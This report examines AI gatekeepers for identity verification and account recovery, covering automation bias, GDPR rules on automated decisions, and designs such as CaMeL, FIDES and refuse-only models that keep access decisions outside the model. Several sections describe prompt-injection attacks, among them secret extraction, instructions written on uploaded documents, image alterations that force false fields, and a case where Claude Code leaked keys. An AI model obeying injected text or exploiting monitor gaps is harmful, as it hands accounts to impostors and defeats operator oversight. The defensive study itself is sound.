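Strict limits also hurt honest customers. A customer whose first photo had glare needs a second try, and if the service locks an account after three failures, a stranger can deliberately lock out the owner. A refusal message such as "The document is blurred" helps an honest customer fix the problem, but a detailed reason also shows an attacker what to change.

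Real attempts aren't independent either, because a persistent attacker learns from each refusal. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence set-ups meant to keep secrets, using a program that made more than 20,000 attacks and revised them according to the replies. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. With only their default safety settings, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 revealed all their secrets within ten rounds, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 took longer. An attacker can also practise elsewhere first, where the operator's limit doesn't apply.

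Ordinary code that checked each reply before the user received it was the only defence that worked, and it let through no secrets in 15,000 attacks. A gatekeeper can't simply copy this method, because the code searched for known secrets. The word "approve" looks the same whether the verdict is right or wrong, so the code would need some other condition to check.

### What human reviewers receive

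Many services send suspicious cases to a person. Because fraud is rare, most of these cases turn out to be honest. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 is fraudulent, and an automated check catches 95 per cent of fraud but also flags 2 per cent of honest applicants. Among 100,000 applicants:

- 100 are fraudulent, and the check flags 95 of them.
- 99,900 are honest, and the check flags 1,998 of them.

Only 95 of the 2,093 alerts, or about 4.5 per cent, are real. At five minutes each, reviewers spend 174 hours checking all the alerts. A reviewer who let every applicant through without looking at the alerts would be right more than 95 per cent of the time.

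If reviewers clear some real fraud by mistake, they make the service less secure than one that rejects everyone the check flags. In the example, the check alone admits five fraudulent applicants and flags the other 95. If reviewers wrongly clear 14 per cent of those 95, a total of 18 get in. Reviewers can also clear nearly 2,000 honest customers whom the check flagged, and this improvement in service may well be worth the loss of security.

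### How well do trained staff recognise faces and fakes?

In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) found that passport officers comparing photos with people standing in front of them accepted 14 per cent of the photos that showed someone else. In a second test, the officers did no better than students. Some officers were very accurate, but accuracy was unrelated to how long they had worked or trained, so operators should test potential reviewers' ability instead of relying on their experience.

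Software can leave people with the hardest part of the task. When a passport office searches its database for an applicant's face, the software returns a list of similar people, and an officer decides whether any of them is the applicant. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* found that people made errors on about half of these lists. Officers who checked an average of 60 lists a day were no better than untrained students. The system's accuracy therefore depends heavily on the officer, however good the software is.

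People are also poor at recognising generated faces. Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid reported in *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy* (2022) that participants were right 48 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing. A second group, which received training and feedback, was right 59 per cent of the time. The participants weren't professional document checkers, but image generators have improved since.

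### The pull of the machine's answer

Reviewers judge less independently if they see the model's verdict first. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* reports experiments in which participants compared pairs of faces that sometimes carried a label stating whether they matched. Without a verdict, participants recognised only 40 to 69 per cent of the pairs that showed two different people. They generally did even worse when the label was wrong, which is a problem for a service that relies on reviewers to overrule wrong answers.

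Psychologists call this tendency automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra effort, and when they viewed AI more favourably. Many review screens also make corrections take extra effort, because the reviewer can accept a recommendation with one click but must fill in a form to reject it. An operator could require the same effort for both answers, or have the reviewer decide before the recommendation appears.

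Frequent requests for approval make the problem worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 80 cases, users had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making clear what it would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that a high approval rate may reflect habit, tiredness or pressure to finish rather than trust in the system.

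Asking people to write rules in advance, so that they face fewer prompts, can weaken protection. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared participants who wrote such rules for an agent with participants who relied on prompts alone. In the initial randomised sample of 94 people, which also included a group with automated approval, rule-writers blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the prompt-only group. Across the full study, rule-writers approved 67 per cent of the overreaching actions they were shown, compared with 40 per cent for the prompt-only group. This second comparison is less reliable because rule-writers saw only the actions that their rules had left open.

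### When advice counts as the decision

An organisation may argue that its model only advises and that an employee decides. This matters in the European Union because Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. The person must still have safeguards in all three cases, and for a contract or consent these include at least the right to have a human intervene, to give their own view and to contest the decision.

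Article 22 is stricter about sensitive data, which includes biometric data used to identify someone. A fully automated decision based on a face match may therefore need explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, even if it is necessary for a contract.

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered the "only advises" argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA ruling. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a poor score, and a lender refused her a loan. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it gave only a broad outline and cited trade secrecy. It also said its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

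The CJEU disagreed. It noted that the word "decision" in Article 22 is broad enough to cover a calculated score, and that banks, according to the German court, refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. Calculating the score is therefore itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The CJEU argued that the law would otherwise have a loophole. The agency could refuse to explain the score because it had not made the decision, and the bank could not explain it because it didn't know how the agency had calculated it.

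*Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen*, a commentary on the ruling, points out that a bank employee made the final decision to refuse the loan. An identity-checking company that sends banks a fraud score could be in the same position as SCHUFA if the banks almost always follow that score.

It is less clear how the ruling applies when a company's own employee approves its model's recommendations. The court's loophole argument concerned three separate parties, whereas here the company that makes the decision can also obtain the explanation. The company would still have to show that its employee really influences the outcome. In a comment published by Mondaq, lawyers note that the meaning of "draws strongly" is uncertain, but that a decision with relevant human intervention is not automated. Approving nearly every recommendation within seconds would be weak evidence of such intervention. Mike (2026)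 argues in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* that the ruling raises questions of transparency and accountability well beyond credit scoring.

A later ruling makes it harder to use a language model for such decisions. Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg* reports that in the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case of February 2025, the court held that an organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. A gatekeeper model can write a clear reason for each refusal, but the face studies showed that the stated reason may not be what produced the verdict.

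Article 22 mainly protects people from unfair refusals and does little to keep impostors out. An impostor whom the model has refused can also request a human review, which gives them another attempt with someone who wants to help a customer.

### Changes to Article 22 under negotiation

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that automated decisions could become the default in areas such as employment and credit, and that human intervention could become a formality.

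The member states have been more cautious. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an April note to national delegations, would keep the prohibition and its limited exceptions but let a company rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision. The draft might therefore make it easier for a bank to argue that automated checks are necessary for opening accounts, but customers would keep their right to human intervention.

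According to *The Digital Omnibus*, an overview by the law firm NautaDutilh, another change proposed by the Council would allow biometric checks that confirm a claimed identity if the data and the means of verification stay under the person's control. A face check on the customer's own phone might qualify, but a selfie sent to a company's gatekeeper model probably would not.

None of this is law yet. The Council announced its negotiating position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026), but talks can't begin until the European Parliament has agreed its own. Rudl (2026) expects that to happen in February (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). Members of Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*), so the final wording could differ considerably. For now, Article 22 applies as it stood when the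 court ruled on SCHUFA.

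## Which designs keep the power to grant access outside the model?

Developers can build the software around a gatekeeper model so that a mistake by the model isn't enough to grant access. This protects against mistakes that filters, second models and reviewers fail to catch. The ideas behind this approach come from older work on computer security.

### A guard that every request must pass

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, assumed that some users might write programs to get at other users' data. He proposed the reference monitor described earlier, which must handle every request, be tamper-proof, and be small enough for experts to show by analysis and testing that it is correct.

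The operating systems of the time failed the last condition because they had more than 100,000 instructions, and Anderson saw no practical way to check every path through them. A language model also fails it, because nobody can work out from its billions of learned numbers which photos will produce the word "approve". An outsider who can change the verdict by writing on a document has also, in effect, tampered with the gatekeeper. A gatekeeper model can therefore supply information to a reference monitor but can't serve as one.

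*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, sets out the principle of complete mediation, which requires a system to check every access to every object. A strict login page is little use if a support tool can replace the password without equivalent checks, as happened in the Instagram takeovers. The tutorial also warns designers against saving time by relying on the remembered result of a previous check. This applies to the saved "verified developer" notes discussed earlier.

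*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how a program with correct code can still misuse its privileges. A company that rented out computer time had a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. The compiler had permission to write to a system folder because it kept usage statistics there. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same folder, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

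Hardy argued that the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, and no way to indicate which one it was using. He proposed the capability, an unforgeable ticket that identifies a file and gives permission to use it. The user would have had to supply a ticket for the billing file, and didn't have one. A support model that can reset any customer's password has the same problem as the compiler, because it acts on an applicant's request with the company's authority. Under Hardy's approach, ordinary code would issue a ticket for one account after the applicant passed the checks, and the model couldn't reset that account's password without it.

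### Two models and a controller

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) applies a similar idea to an assistant that reads its owner's email. A "privileged" model takes the owner's requests and can use tools, but never receives text from outsiders. A "quarantined" model processes that text but has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes material between them.

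Suppose the owner requests a summary of the latest email. The privileged model sends the controller a command to fetch the email, and the controller stores it under a label such as VAR1. The privileged model then requests a summary of VAR1. The controller passes the text to the quarantined model, stores the summary as VAR2, and displays it when the privileged model sends the command. The privileged model handles only the labels, so an instruction hidden in the email can distort the summary but can't reach the model that has tools.

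Willison allowed an exception when the quarantined model has to pick from a fixed list of categories. The controller can then confirm that the answer is on the list and pass it on. He called his solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants more complicated and less pleasant to use, and because a single programming mistake that lets untrusted text through would defeat it.

### Labels that follow the data

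The dual-model pattern protects the choice of actions but not the data used in them. In an example Willison later gave, a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested in a meeting. The assistant can correctly decide to send an email but still take the wrong address from doctored meeting notes.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, was designed to close this gap. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works:

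1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program, written in a restricted version of the Python language, before anyone reads untrusted data.
2. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs something from an untrusted text, such as an address, the quarantined model extracts it.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with the people who may read it.
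5. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the labels and allows or denies the call.

One such policy allows a password change only if the new password came from the user. If a malicious email supplies the password, the interpreter blocks the call, even when the email has fully compromised the quarantined model.

In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft present a related system called FIDES. Information-flow control means tracking how data influences other data. If a program computes a result from a and b, the result's label is

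label(a) ⊔ label(b),

where ⊔ picks the more restrictive of the two. Anything computed from trusted and untrusted data therefore counts as untrusted. A typical policy allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if everything that led to the choice of that action is trusted. FIDES hides untrusted text from its main model so that this model's later decisions can still count as trusted.

FIDES also labels the form of each answer. Free text can carry a set of instructions, but a yes or no carries only one bit of information. An operator may therefore let a yes-or-no answer drawn from untrusted text, such as whether an email requests a meeting, influence an action. Costa and colleagues consider a single bit unlikely to carry an attack.

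### Six patterns for agents

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees. They recommend restricting agents so that untrusted input can't trigger any consequential action once a model has read it. They describe six ways to do this, each of which still leaves some attacks possible.

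| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Make it pick the wrong action from the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading untrusted data | Change the content of an action, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, and another component combines the answers | Make the answer about their own document wrong |
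| Dual model | Only a model without tools reads untrusted text | Distort what that model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program in advance, as in CaMeL | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the customer's message before the model writes its reply | Influence the step before the deletion |

The action selector suits a support chatbot. In one of the examples, the model can direct a customer to the settings page for changing a password, but can't change the password. A wrong choice does little harm because anyone may visit that page, and the page runs its own checks. However, the design makes a chatbot less flexible. When a furniture shop's chatbot accepts only requests similar to those on an approved list, it also blocks reasonable requests that the developers didn't foresee.

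### When the user may be the attacker

Most of this work concerns an assistant whose user is honest but whose incoming emails may be malicious. Willison's pattern, CaMeL and FIDES all treat the user's messages as trusted. In account recovery, the person typing may be an impostor, and CaMeL's password policy would then accept the impostor's new password because it treats whoever is typing as the user. A gatekeeper has to treat the applicant's messages as untrusted too, and trust only the operator's procedure.

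An impostor also doesn't need to add a new action. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents and shows that outsiders can't change an agent's plan. But untrusted data can still steer which branch of the plan the agent follows. For example, a recovery plan might be "if the document is genuine, send the link, otherwise refuse". An impostor can get the link by controlling a single bit, the yes-or-no result of the document check.

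A wrong answer matters less in an invoice-sorting system that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe than in a passport check. Someone could trick the model into classifying a malicious file as an invoice, but they could get the same result by submitting a real one. An impostor has no legitimate way to get a "yes" about someone else's passport.

*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026), a mathematical analysis of such systems, assumes that the attacker chooses the quarantined model's answer. A gatekeeper's designers can test their design with the same assumption. If the service would still be secure with the attacker writing the model's output, the design keeps the power to grant access outside the model.

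Strict labels pass this test, but a policy that accepts only trusted influences would never approve a recovery based on uploaded documents, because everything an applicant submits is untrusted. To approve any, the operator must declare at some point that an untrusted value is good enough. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) presents a programming language for agents that requires an explicit command, "endorse", for such exceptions. An auditor can then find every place where the operator has decided to trust an outsider's data.

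### Fewer successful attacks, fewer completed tasks

Researchers often test these systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and messaging software. The attacks are prompt injections in data the assistant reads. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o and checked the apparently successful attacks by hand. The percentages are the share of tasks completed without an attack.

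| | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policy checks | FIDES with policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 152 | 0 | 0 |
| Office tasks | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel tasks | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking tasks | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Messaging tasks | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four settings, the ordinary agent completed 84 per cent of tasks without policy checks and 42 per cent with them. FIDES completed 50 per cent with checks, recovering only about a fifth of the loss. Part of the shortfall came from GPT-4o's mistakes in handling hidden values, since using OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length, raised FIDES's score on travel tasks from 41 to 68 per cent. Other tasks failed because they required what the policies are designed to prevent. Many banking tasks, for example, told the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in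 it.

The policy checks provided much of the protection, since FIDES without them let 21 attacks through. The counts of zero successful attacks still somewhat overstate how secure the design would be in practice. Costa and colleagues marked data as untrusted wherever the benchmark contained an attack on that kind of data, but a real operator doesn't know in advance where attacks will appear. They also didn't count attacks that only altered the text of an answer. That is reasonable for an assistant, but the text of a gatekeeper's answer may be the access decision.

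Results for CaMeL vary with the model and the policies. *ConfGuard* (2026) cites a figure of 77 per cent of AgentDojo tasks completed. In tests by Nikolaou and colleagues with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, CaMeL completed 49 of the 97 tasks with no attacks present, and their own system, CaMeLoT, completed 51. Both systems blocked the same 17 harmless tasks, and on another 22 the model's plan passed the checks but didn't do what the user wanted. In tests by Garby and colleagues, turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of banking tasks it completed.

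Garby and colleagues' agent completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its checks turned off, and resisted attacks in all but two of 1,296 runs. Its security also rests on a computer-checked proof that untrusted or secret data can't influence a result without the result's label showing it.

CaMeLoT checks the whole plan before anything runs, so it can enforce the order of steps. For example, an operator could require that no plan sends a reset link before the identity check. In a simulation of a security team's work, CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. Nikolaou and colleagues expected this gap because they had chosen rules that CaMeL can't easily express. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another monitor whose rules can depend on more than the current action, including which model call produced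 a request and which approvals the request has received.

### Training a model to rank instructions

Developers also train models to give the operator's instructions priority over the user's, and to give both priority over text in documents. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) notes that training on conflicting instructions makes models more robust. But a model can still overlook an instruction, misjudge which one takes priority, or reason correctly and then write an answer that doesn't follow from its reasoning.

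Open models score only about half as well when instructions conflict as when they agree, according to a benchmark cited in *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026). *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites recent evaluations that found commercial models brittle too. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, calls this kind of protection "probabilistic at best" and argues that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component.

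Fewer attacks succeed against a well-trained model, so an operator still benefits from using one. Willison's controller, however, never passes the applicant's text to the model with tools, so that model has no conflicting instructions to rank.

### One recovery request, four designs

Suppose an impostor tries to take over someone's account by telling the service that she has lost her phone and can't open her old email. She asks for the reset link to go to a new address and uploads a photo of a driving licence and a selfie. Whether she succeeds depends on how the service divides the work between the model and ordinary code.

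In the riskiest design, the model reads the chat and the images, decides whether to grant access, and can then change the email address and send the link itself, with no further check. A forged licence, an altered image, instructions written on the licence, or the story about the phone can lead it to grant access to the wrong person. If its tools work on any account, one successful attack can also expose other customers.

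A service can instead have the model return "approve" or "reject" for this one account and have code change the address. The impostor can then no longer reach other accounts, and the code can limit attempts or impose a waiting period. But anything that could cause a wrong "approve" before still can, and the code has no independent evidence for checking the model's decision.

The service could also have the model extract fixed fields and let code decide. A model that sees only the licence returns the name, date of birth, document number and expiry date. Code checks the format and compares the fields with the account record. The story in the chat can't influence this model, because it never receives the chat. Hidden text on the licence can't make it send a link, but can still change a field. The code applies the rule

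grant only if M(x) = r,

where x is the photo, M(x) the fields the model reports and r the details on record.

Say the owner was born on 14 March 1988 and the impostor on 2 July 1995. The impostor uploads her own licence, altered so that the model reports the owner's details, including the date 1988-03-14. This date is valid, in the right format and equal to the one on record, so it passes both the format check and the comparison. The code works as designed but still lets the impostor in. A forged licence showing the owner's details would also pass, even if the model read every character correctly.

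The rule makes the attacker's work harder. She has to know the details on record, perhaps from a data leak, and in earlier tests, forcing several false answers with one altered image was harder than forcing one. But other automatic checks on the fields add little. *ConfGuard*, a monitor for agents that maintain industrial machines, tests whether a value is physically plausible, and the owner's date of birth is. CaMeL checks where a value came from, but a rule that rejected values because they came from an applicant's photo would also reject every honest applicant.

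The selfie weakens this design further. If the model judges whether the selfie matches the licence and returns the result as a true-or-false field, the grant may depend entirely on that field. The model is then deciding who gets access again, even though the software diagram assigns that decision to code.

In the strictest design, code grants access based only on authenticated facts, meaning those whose source it can verify. Examples are a response from a passkey already registered to the account and, with some limits, signed credentials. A model may still explain the process and answer questions, but nothing it writes counts as evidence, so an impostor who deceives it gets only bad advice.

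| Design | Changing what the model perceives | Giving it instructions | Persuading it | Missing check in the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model decides and acts | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Model decides, code acts | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Model extracts fields, code decides | Open | Open, but only to change fields | Closed if the model never sees the chat | Open |
| Code relies on authenticated facts | Closed | Closed | Closed | Open |

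### What written rules miss

The strictest design also turns away a real owner who has lost every device registered to the account. Code that compares a licence with the account record will also reject an owner who has changed her surname since opening the account, unless someone has written a rule for this case. A person, or a good model, could see from a marriage certificate why the names differ.

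*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concedes that fixed rules fit agents poorly. A phone app does a fixed set of tasks, so its developer can list the permissions it needs in advance. An agent's permissions depend on what its user asks for in ordinary language, and may have to change during the task. *Kairos* (2026), which describes another monitor for agents, notes that whether an action is authorized can depend on intentions that nobody could specify beforehand.

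Adding a rule for every exception is also risky. In Hardy's operating system, the test for whether a program could open a file eventually contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s. Each new permission created security problems in programs that had been safe, and each new restriction broke programs that had worked. A rulebook meant to cover every reason for a mismatched surname could become too large to verify, and so fail Anderson's third condition.

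### A model that can refuse but never grant

One way to use a model's judgement without trusting it is to let it refuse a request, or escalate it to a person, but never grant one. The service then grants a request only if

C and not V,

where C means that the request meets the code's conditions and V means that the model objects. However badly the model behaves, the service can't automatically grant anything that the code alone would have refused. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended a similar principle, in which a lock needs two keys held separately. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes a monitor with four layers of ordinary code that follows the same logic. Any layer can block an agent's action, and the action goes ahead only if all four let it pass.

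This protection also turns away some legitimate owners. In the earlier example, 1,000 of 100,000 recovery requests came from impostors. Suppose the code accepts all 99,000 owners and 20 impostors, and the model then flags half of those impostors and 2 per cent of the owners. Blocking every flagged request stops 10 impostors and turns away 1,980 owners, or 198 owners for each impostor. Blocking is worthwhile only if a takeover does more than 198 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. If the flagged requests are escalated instead, reviewers have to check 1,990 of them, which takes about 166 hours at five minutes each.

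If the impostors learn to manipulate the refuse-only model, all 20 get in, as they would have without it, but the service still turns away the 1,980 owners.

The operator may not notice when a model that can only refuse access fails to refuse someone it should. Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to specify who may have access, rather than who may not. A faulty rule that grants permission tends to refuse people, who soon complain, while a faulty rule that excludes people tends to let them in, and they have no reason to report it. A refuse-only model works by exclusion, so the operator has to test whether it still blocks simulated attacks.

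Two common-sense adjustments can also destroy the guarantee. An operator may relax the code's conditions because the model is there to catch suspicious cases. If the code ends up checking only that the account exists, any request for an existing account succeeds unless the model flags it, which makes the model the gatekeeper again. Escalation can have a similar effect if reviewers can approve requests that the code would refuse, because an impostor without the right evidence then benefits from reaching a reviewer. Reviewers therefore need their own minimum requirements for evidence, which a convincing story can't replace.

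*Kairos* lets a monitor hold an action and decide later, because a monitor that must decide immediately will either refuse some legitimate actions or allow some attacks. Changes inside a system are easy to hold because the monitor can discard them, but a message to an outsider cannot be undone once sent. A recovery service could likewise hold a change of email address for several days, notify the old address, and discard the change if the owner objects.

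A refuse-only model can use judgement only to block access. It can refuse a request that looks wrong even though it satisfies every written rule, but it can't help the owner with the new surname, because the code has already rejected her and the model can't overrule it.

### Bad rules and faulty code

A reference monitor enforces whatever rules people give it, including mistaken ones. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* says that checking whether a policy matches what people intended is an open research problem. In one of its 11 case studies, Claude Code needed human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown places, but the developers had mistakenly exempted one. An instruction hidden in a file could make Claude Code use this command to leak secret keys.

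A rule can also differ from its description. Nikolaou and colleagues describe one rule as "Human approval before strong action", but the formula that the computer checks requires only that the agent has requested approval. Unless the request function waits for a "yes", a plan could pass even if the agent disconnects a computer from the network before anyone answers the request. A recovery service would make the same mistake if its rule required an identity check but didn't require the applicant to pass it.

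Even a good rule protects data only if the code enforces it correctly. Garby and colleagues found two flaws through which confidential data could escape CaMeL's tracking, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* reports that its own system inherits one of them. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that CaMeL's use of Python makes it hard to prove in advance where information will flow.

Formal proofs can reduce this risk. *Tether* (2026) presents a policy engine with computer-checked proofs, arguing that people who combine many rules need assurance that the result has no subtle gaps. Such a proof covers only the rules and software described in it, not a second support tool that changes passwords without consulting the monitor. Similarly, the monitor in *Causality Laundering* is certain to run only because the agent, in the setup described, has no other way to reach its tools.

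Later changes can also make a sound design unsafe. Hardy's compiler was correct when its programmers wrote it, but became unsafe when someone gave it permission to write in the system folder. To find the problem in advance, someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. The operator of a gatekeeper faces the same task each time the model gets a new tool or an existing tool gets access to more accounts.

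## What evidence can be verified without judging appearances?

A service that grants access only on authenticated facts needs evidence that software can check without judging how anything looks. Most such evidence relies on digital signatures. The signer keeps one key private and publishes a matching public key, with which anyone can compute

Verify(public key, message, signature) = true or false.

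Nobody can in practice produce a valid digital signature for a new message without the private key. Making a forgery look more convincing doesn't help, and words hidden in the message can't change the result of the check. But a valid signature shows only that someone with the private key signed the message. The message may still be false, or describe someone other than the person who submits it.

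### What a passport chip proves

An electronic passport has a chip that stores the holder's printed details and portrait. More than 140 states and other bodies issue such passports, and over a billion are in circulation, according to *ePassport Basics* from ICAO, the UN agency that sets passport standards.

The state that issues a passport computes a hash of each group of data on the chip and signs the list of hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. ICAO's *Security Mechanisms for MRTDs* describes how to check the signed list. A program first confirms that the signing key's certificate traces back to the issuing country's national certificate. It then verifies the signature, hashes the data on the chip and compares the results with the list. If someone has replaced the portrait, its hash will not match.

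Checking the signed data on a document's chip would probably have stopped the man who opened 47 accounts at ABN AMRO with copies of other people's documents. A photo of a document doesn't contain that data, so his doctored selfies wouldn't have been enough.

However, someone who has read a chip can copy its data exactly, and the signature on the copy is still valid. ICAO therefore recommends that the inspector also examine the passport itself, which an online service can't do. Issuing states can protect against copying, for example by giving the chip its own private key in secure memory. The inspecting system sends a random number, the chip signs it, and the system checks the signature with a public key that the state has vouched for. A copy lacks the private key, so it can't sign a new number. But this protection is optional, so a service that requires it will reject some people with genuine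 passports.

A genuine chip also doesn't show that the applicant is the rightful holder. A thief can hold a stolen passport against a phone and pass every check so far, so the service still has to compare the applicant's face with the portrait. The signature helps because it shows that the portrait came from the state, so an impostor controls only the selfie.

Signatures can't correct a passport office's mistakes. Secure Identity Alliance's *Understanding Public Key Infrastructure (PKI) in Passport Management* distinguishes counterfeit passports from stolen blanks and from genuine passports obtained with a false application. A chip check should expose a counterfeit, and a stolen blank unless the thief can get the state to sign the data on its chip. It can't expose a falsely obtained passport or one with a morphed portrait, because the state signed both.

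The program also needs the right national certificates. Countries can exchange them directly or through an ICAO directory that has 107 participants. Nigeria joined the directory in 2009, but ITEdgeNews' *Nigeria integrates e-passports into ICAO global trust network* (2026) reports that it integrated its national certificates only in July 2026. ICAO warns that an electronic passport has little advantage over an ordinary one if nobody authenticates the chip.

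### Driving licences on a phone

A mobile driving licence is a signed licence stored on a phone. The standard ISO/IEC 18013-5 covers showing it in person, and ISO (2024) extended this to presenting it online. The licensing agency signs a separate hash of each detail, along with the phone's public key. The phone proves it has the matching private key each time the holder presents the licence, so a copy of the data is useless on another phone. The separate hashes let the holder prove their age without revealing their address.

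A successful check shows that the agency issued these details to this phone. ISO notes that the standard leaves the verifier to confirm that the person presenting the licence is the one it describes.

The agency that issues a mobile licence may itself have relied on a picture. According to NIST, a US state issuing one remotely typically confirms the details of the applicant's existing licence and compares the applicant's face with the photo on file. The agency at least uses its own photo, but an impostor who passes this check once receives a signed licence that every service trusting the agency may then accept.

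Banks therefore need to know how carefully an agency checked a licence holder's identity. OpenID Foundation's *Proposed mDL Metadata Framework to support KYC CIP Compliance* (2025) finds that mobile driving licences have no consistent, machine-readable way to convey this. NIST's *Building Assurance in the mDL Ecosystem* proposes adding details of the issuing process to the signed data. In the meantime, AAMVA, the association of North American licensing agencies, publishes a list of trusted issuers' keys. According to June 2026 slides on the website of the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, a key on the list belongs to a recognised issuer that follows AAMVA's security and privacy rules. A bank still has to decide whether that is enough to open an account.

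Only some US states offer digital driver's licences. In February 2026, 13 states and Puerto Rico offered them in Apple's Wallet app, according to MacRumors (2026), which advised users to keep carrying a physical licence. Other apps extend this coverage somewhat. *Finally TSA Now Accepts Digital IDs From Illinois Residents*, a post on the travel blog The Bulkhead Seat, lists 21 states and territories whose digital IDs airport security accepts.

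### The EU wallet in December 2026

The EU's digital identity wallet is an app for storing identity cards, driving licences, education records and other documents. Every member state is supposed to offer one by 24 December 2026, but Gatis Ozols, a senior Latvian official, said in early December that practically no country would meet the deadline, and that the European Commission was still working on the certification requirements. The wallet is now likely to launch in the first half of 2027 (Daily Baltic, *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027*, 2026).

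Other counts are slightly higher. Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported in September that three countries had delivered wallets. A vendor's tracker, *Where each country in Europe stands on EUDI Wallet adoption* (2026), also listed three wallets in production on 26 October, with eight in public pilots and 22 in closed ones. However, ten of the 37 jurisdictions it covers are outside the EU. The counts probably differ because some launches are partial. For example, the tracker lists Denmark's app as "Live / Pending" but notes that it doesn't yet have all the functions of an EU wallet.

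Germany plans to launch its wallet, d-you, on 2 January 2027, and IT Finanzmagazin's *D-You* (2026) still gave that date in late November. According to Leisegang's *Das sind die Hürden zum Start der digitalen Brieftasche „d‑you"* (2026), the wallet will at first contain only the digital identity card, and the government might postpone the launch if security risks remain. The federal security agency planned to publish its technical requirements only at the end of 2026, days before the launch date.

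Leisegang also describes a dispute about whether the German wallet should use signed data. The existing online identity card sends data through a secure channel, which assures the recipient that the data is genuine. The government chose signed data for the wallet despite experts' warnings. A signature remains valid when someone copies the data, so a company that leaks a customer's signed details also leaks proof that they are real. Data sent through the secure channel carries no such proof once it leaves the channel.

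Public services must accept the wallet by the end of 2026, and certain regulated and larger private services by the end of 2027, according to *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)* from Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA). A bank that wants to replace its selfie check this winter will therefore need another method for most of its customers.

Mayo (2026), in *29. EUDIW hoists a red flag*, doubts that the wallet will solve the identity problem, because it verifies credentials but may not establish who is presenting them. His criticism is fair, but it also applies to passports and mobile licences. A service can still benefit from using the wallet as strong evidence about a document and asking for separate evidence about the person.

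### Passkeys and messages to a known address

A passkey is a private key that a phone, computer or security key creates for one account on one website. The website stores the matching public key. At login, the site sends a random number, and the device signs a message that includes this number and the site's identity, usually after the user unlocks the device with a fingerprint, face or PIN. A fake website can't reuse the signature on the real one, because the signed message contains the fake site's identity.

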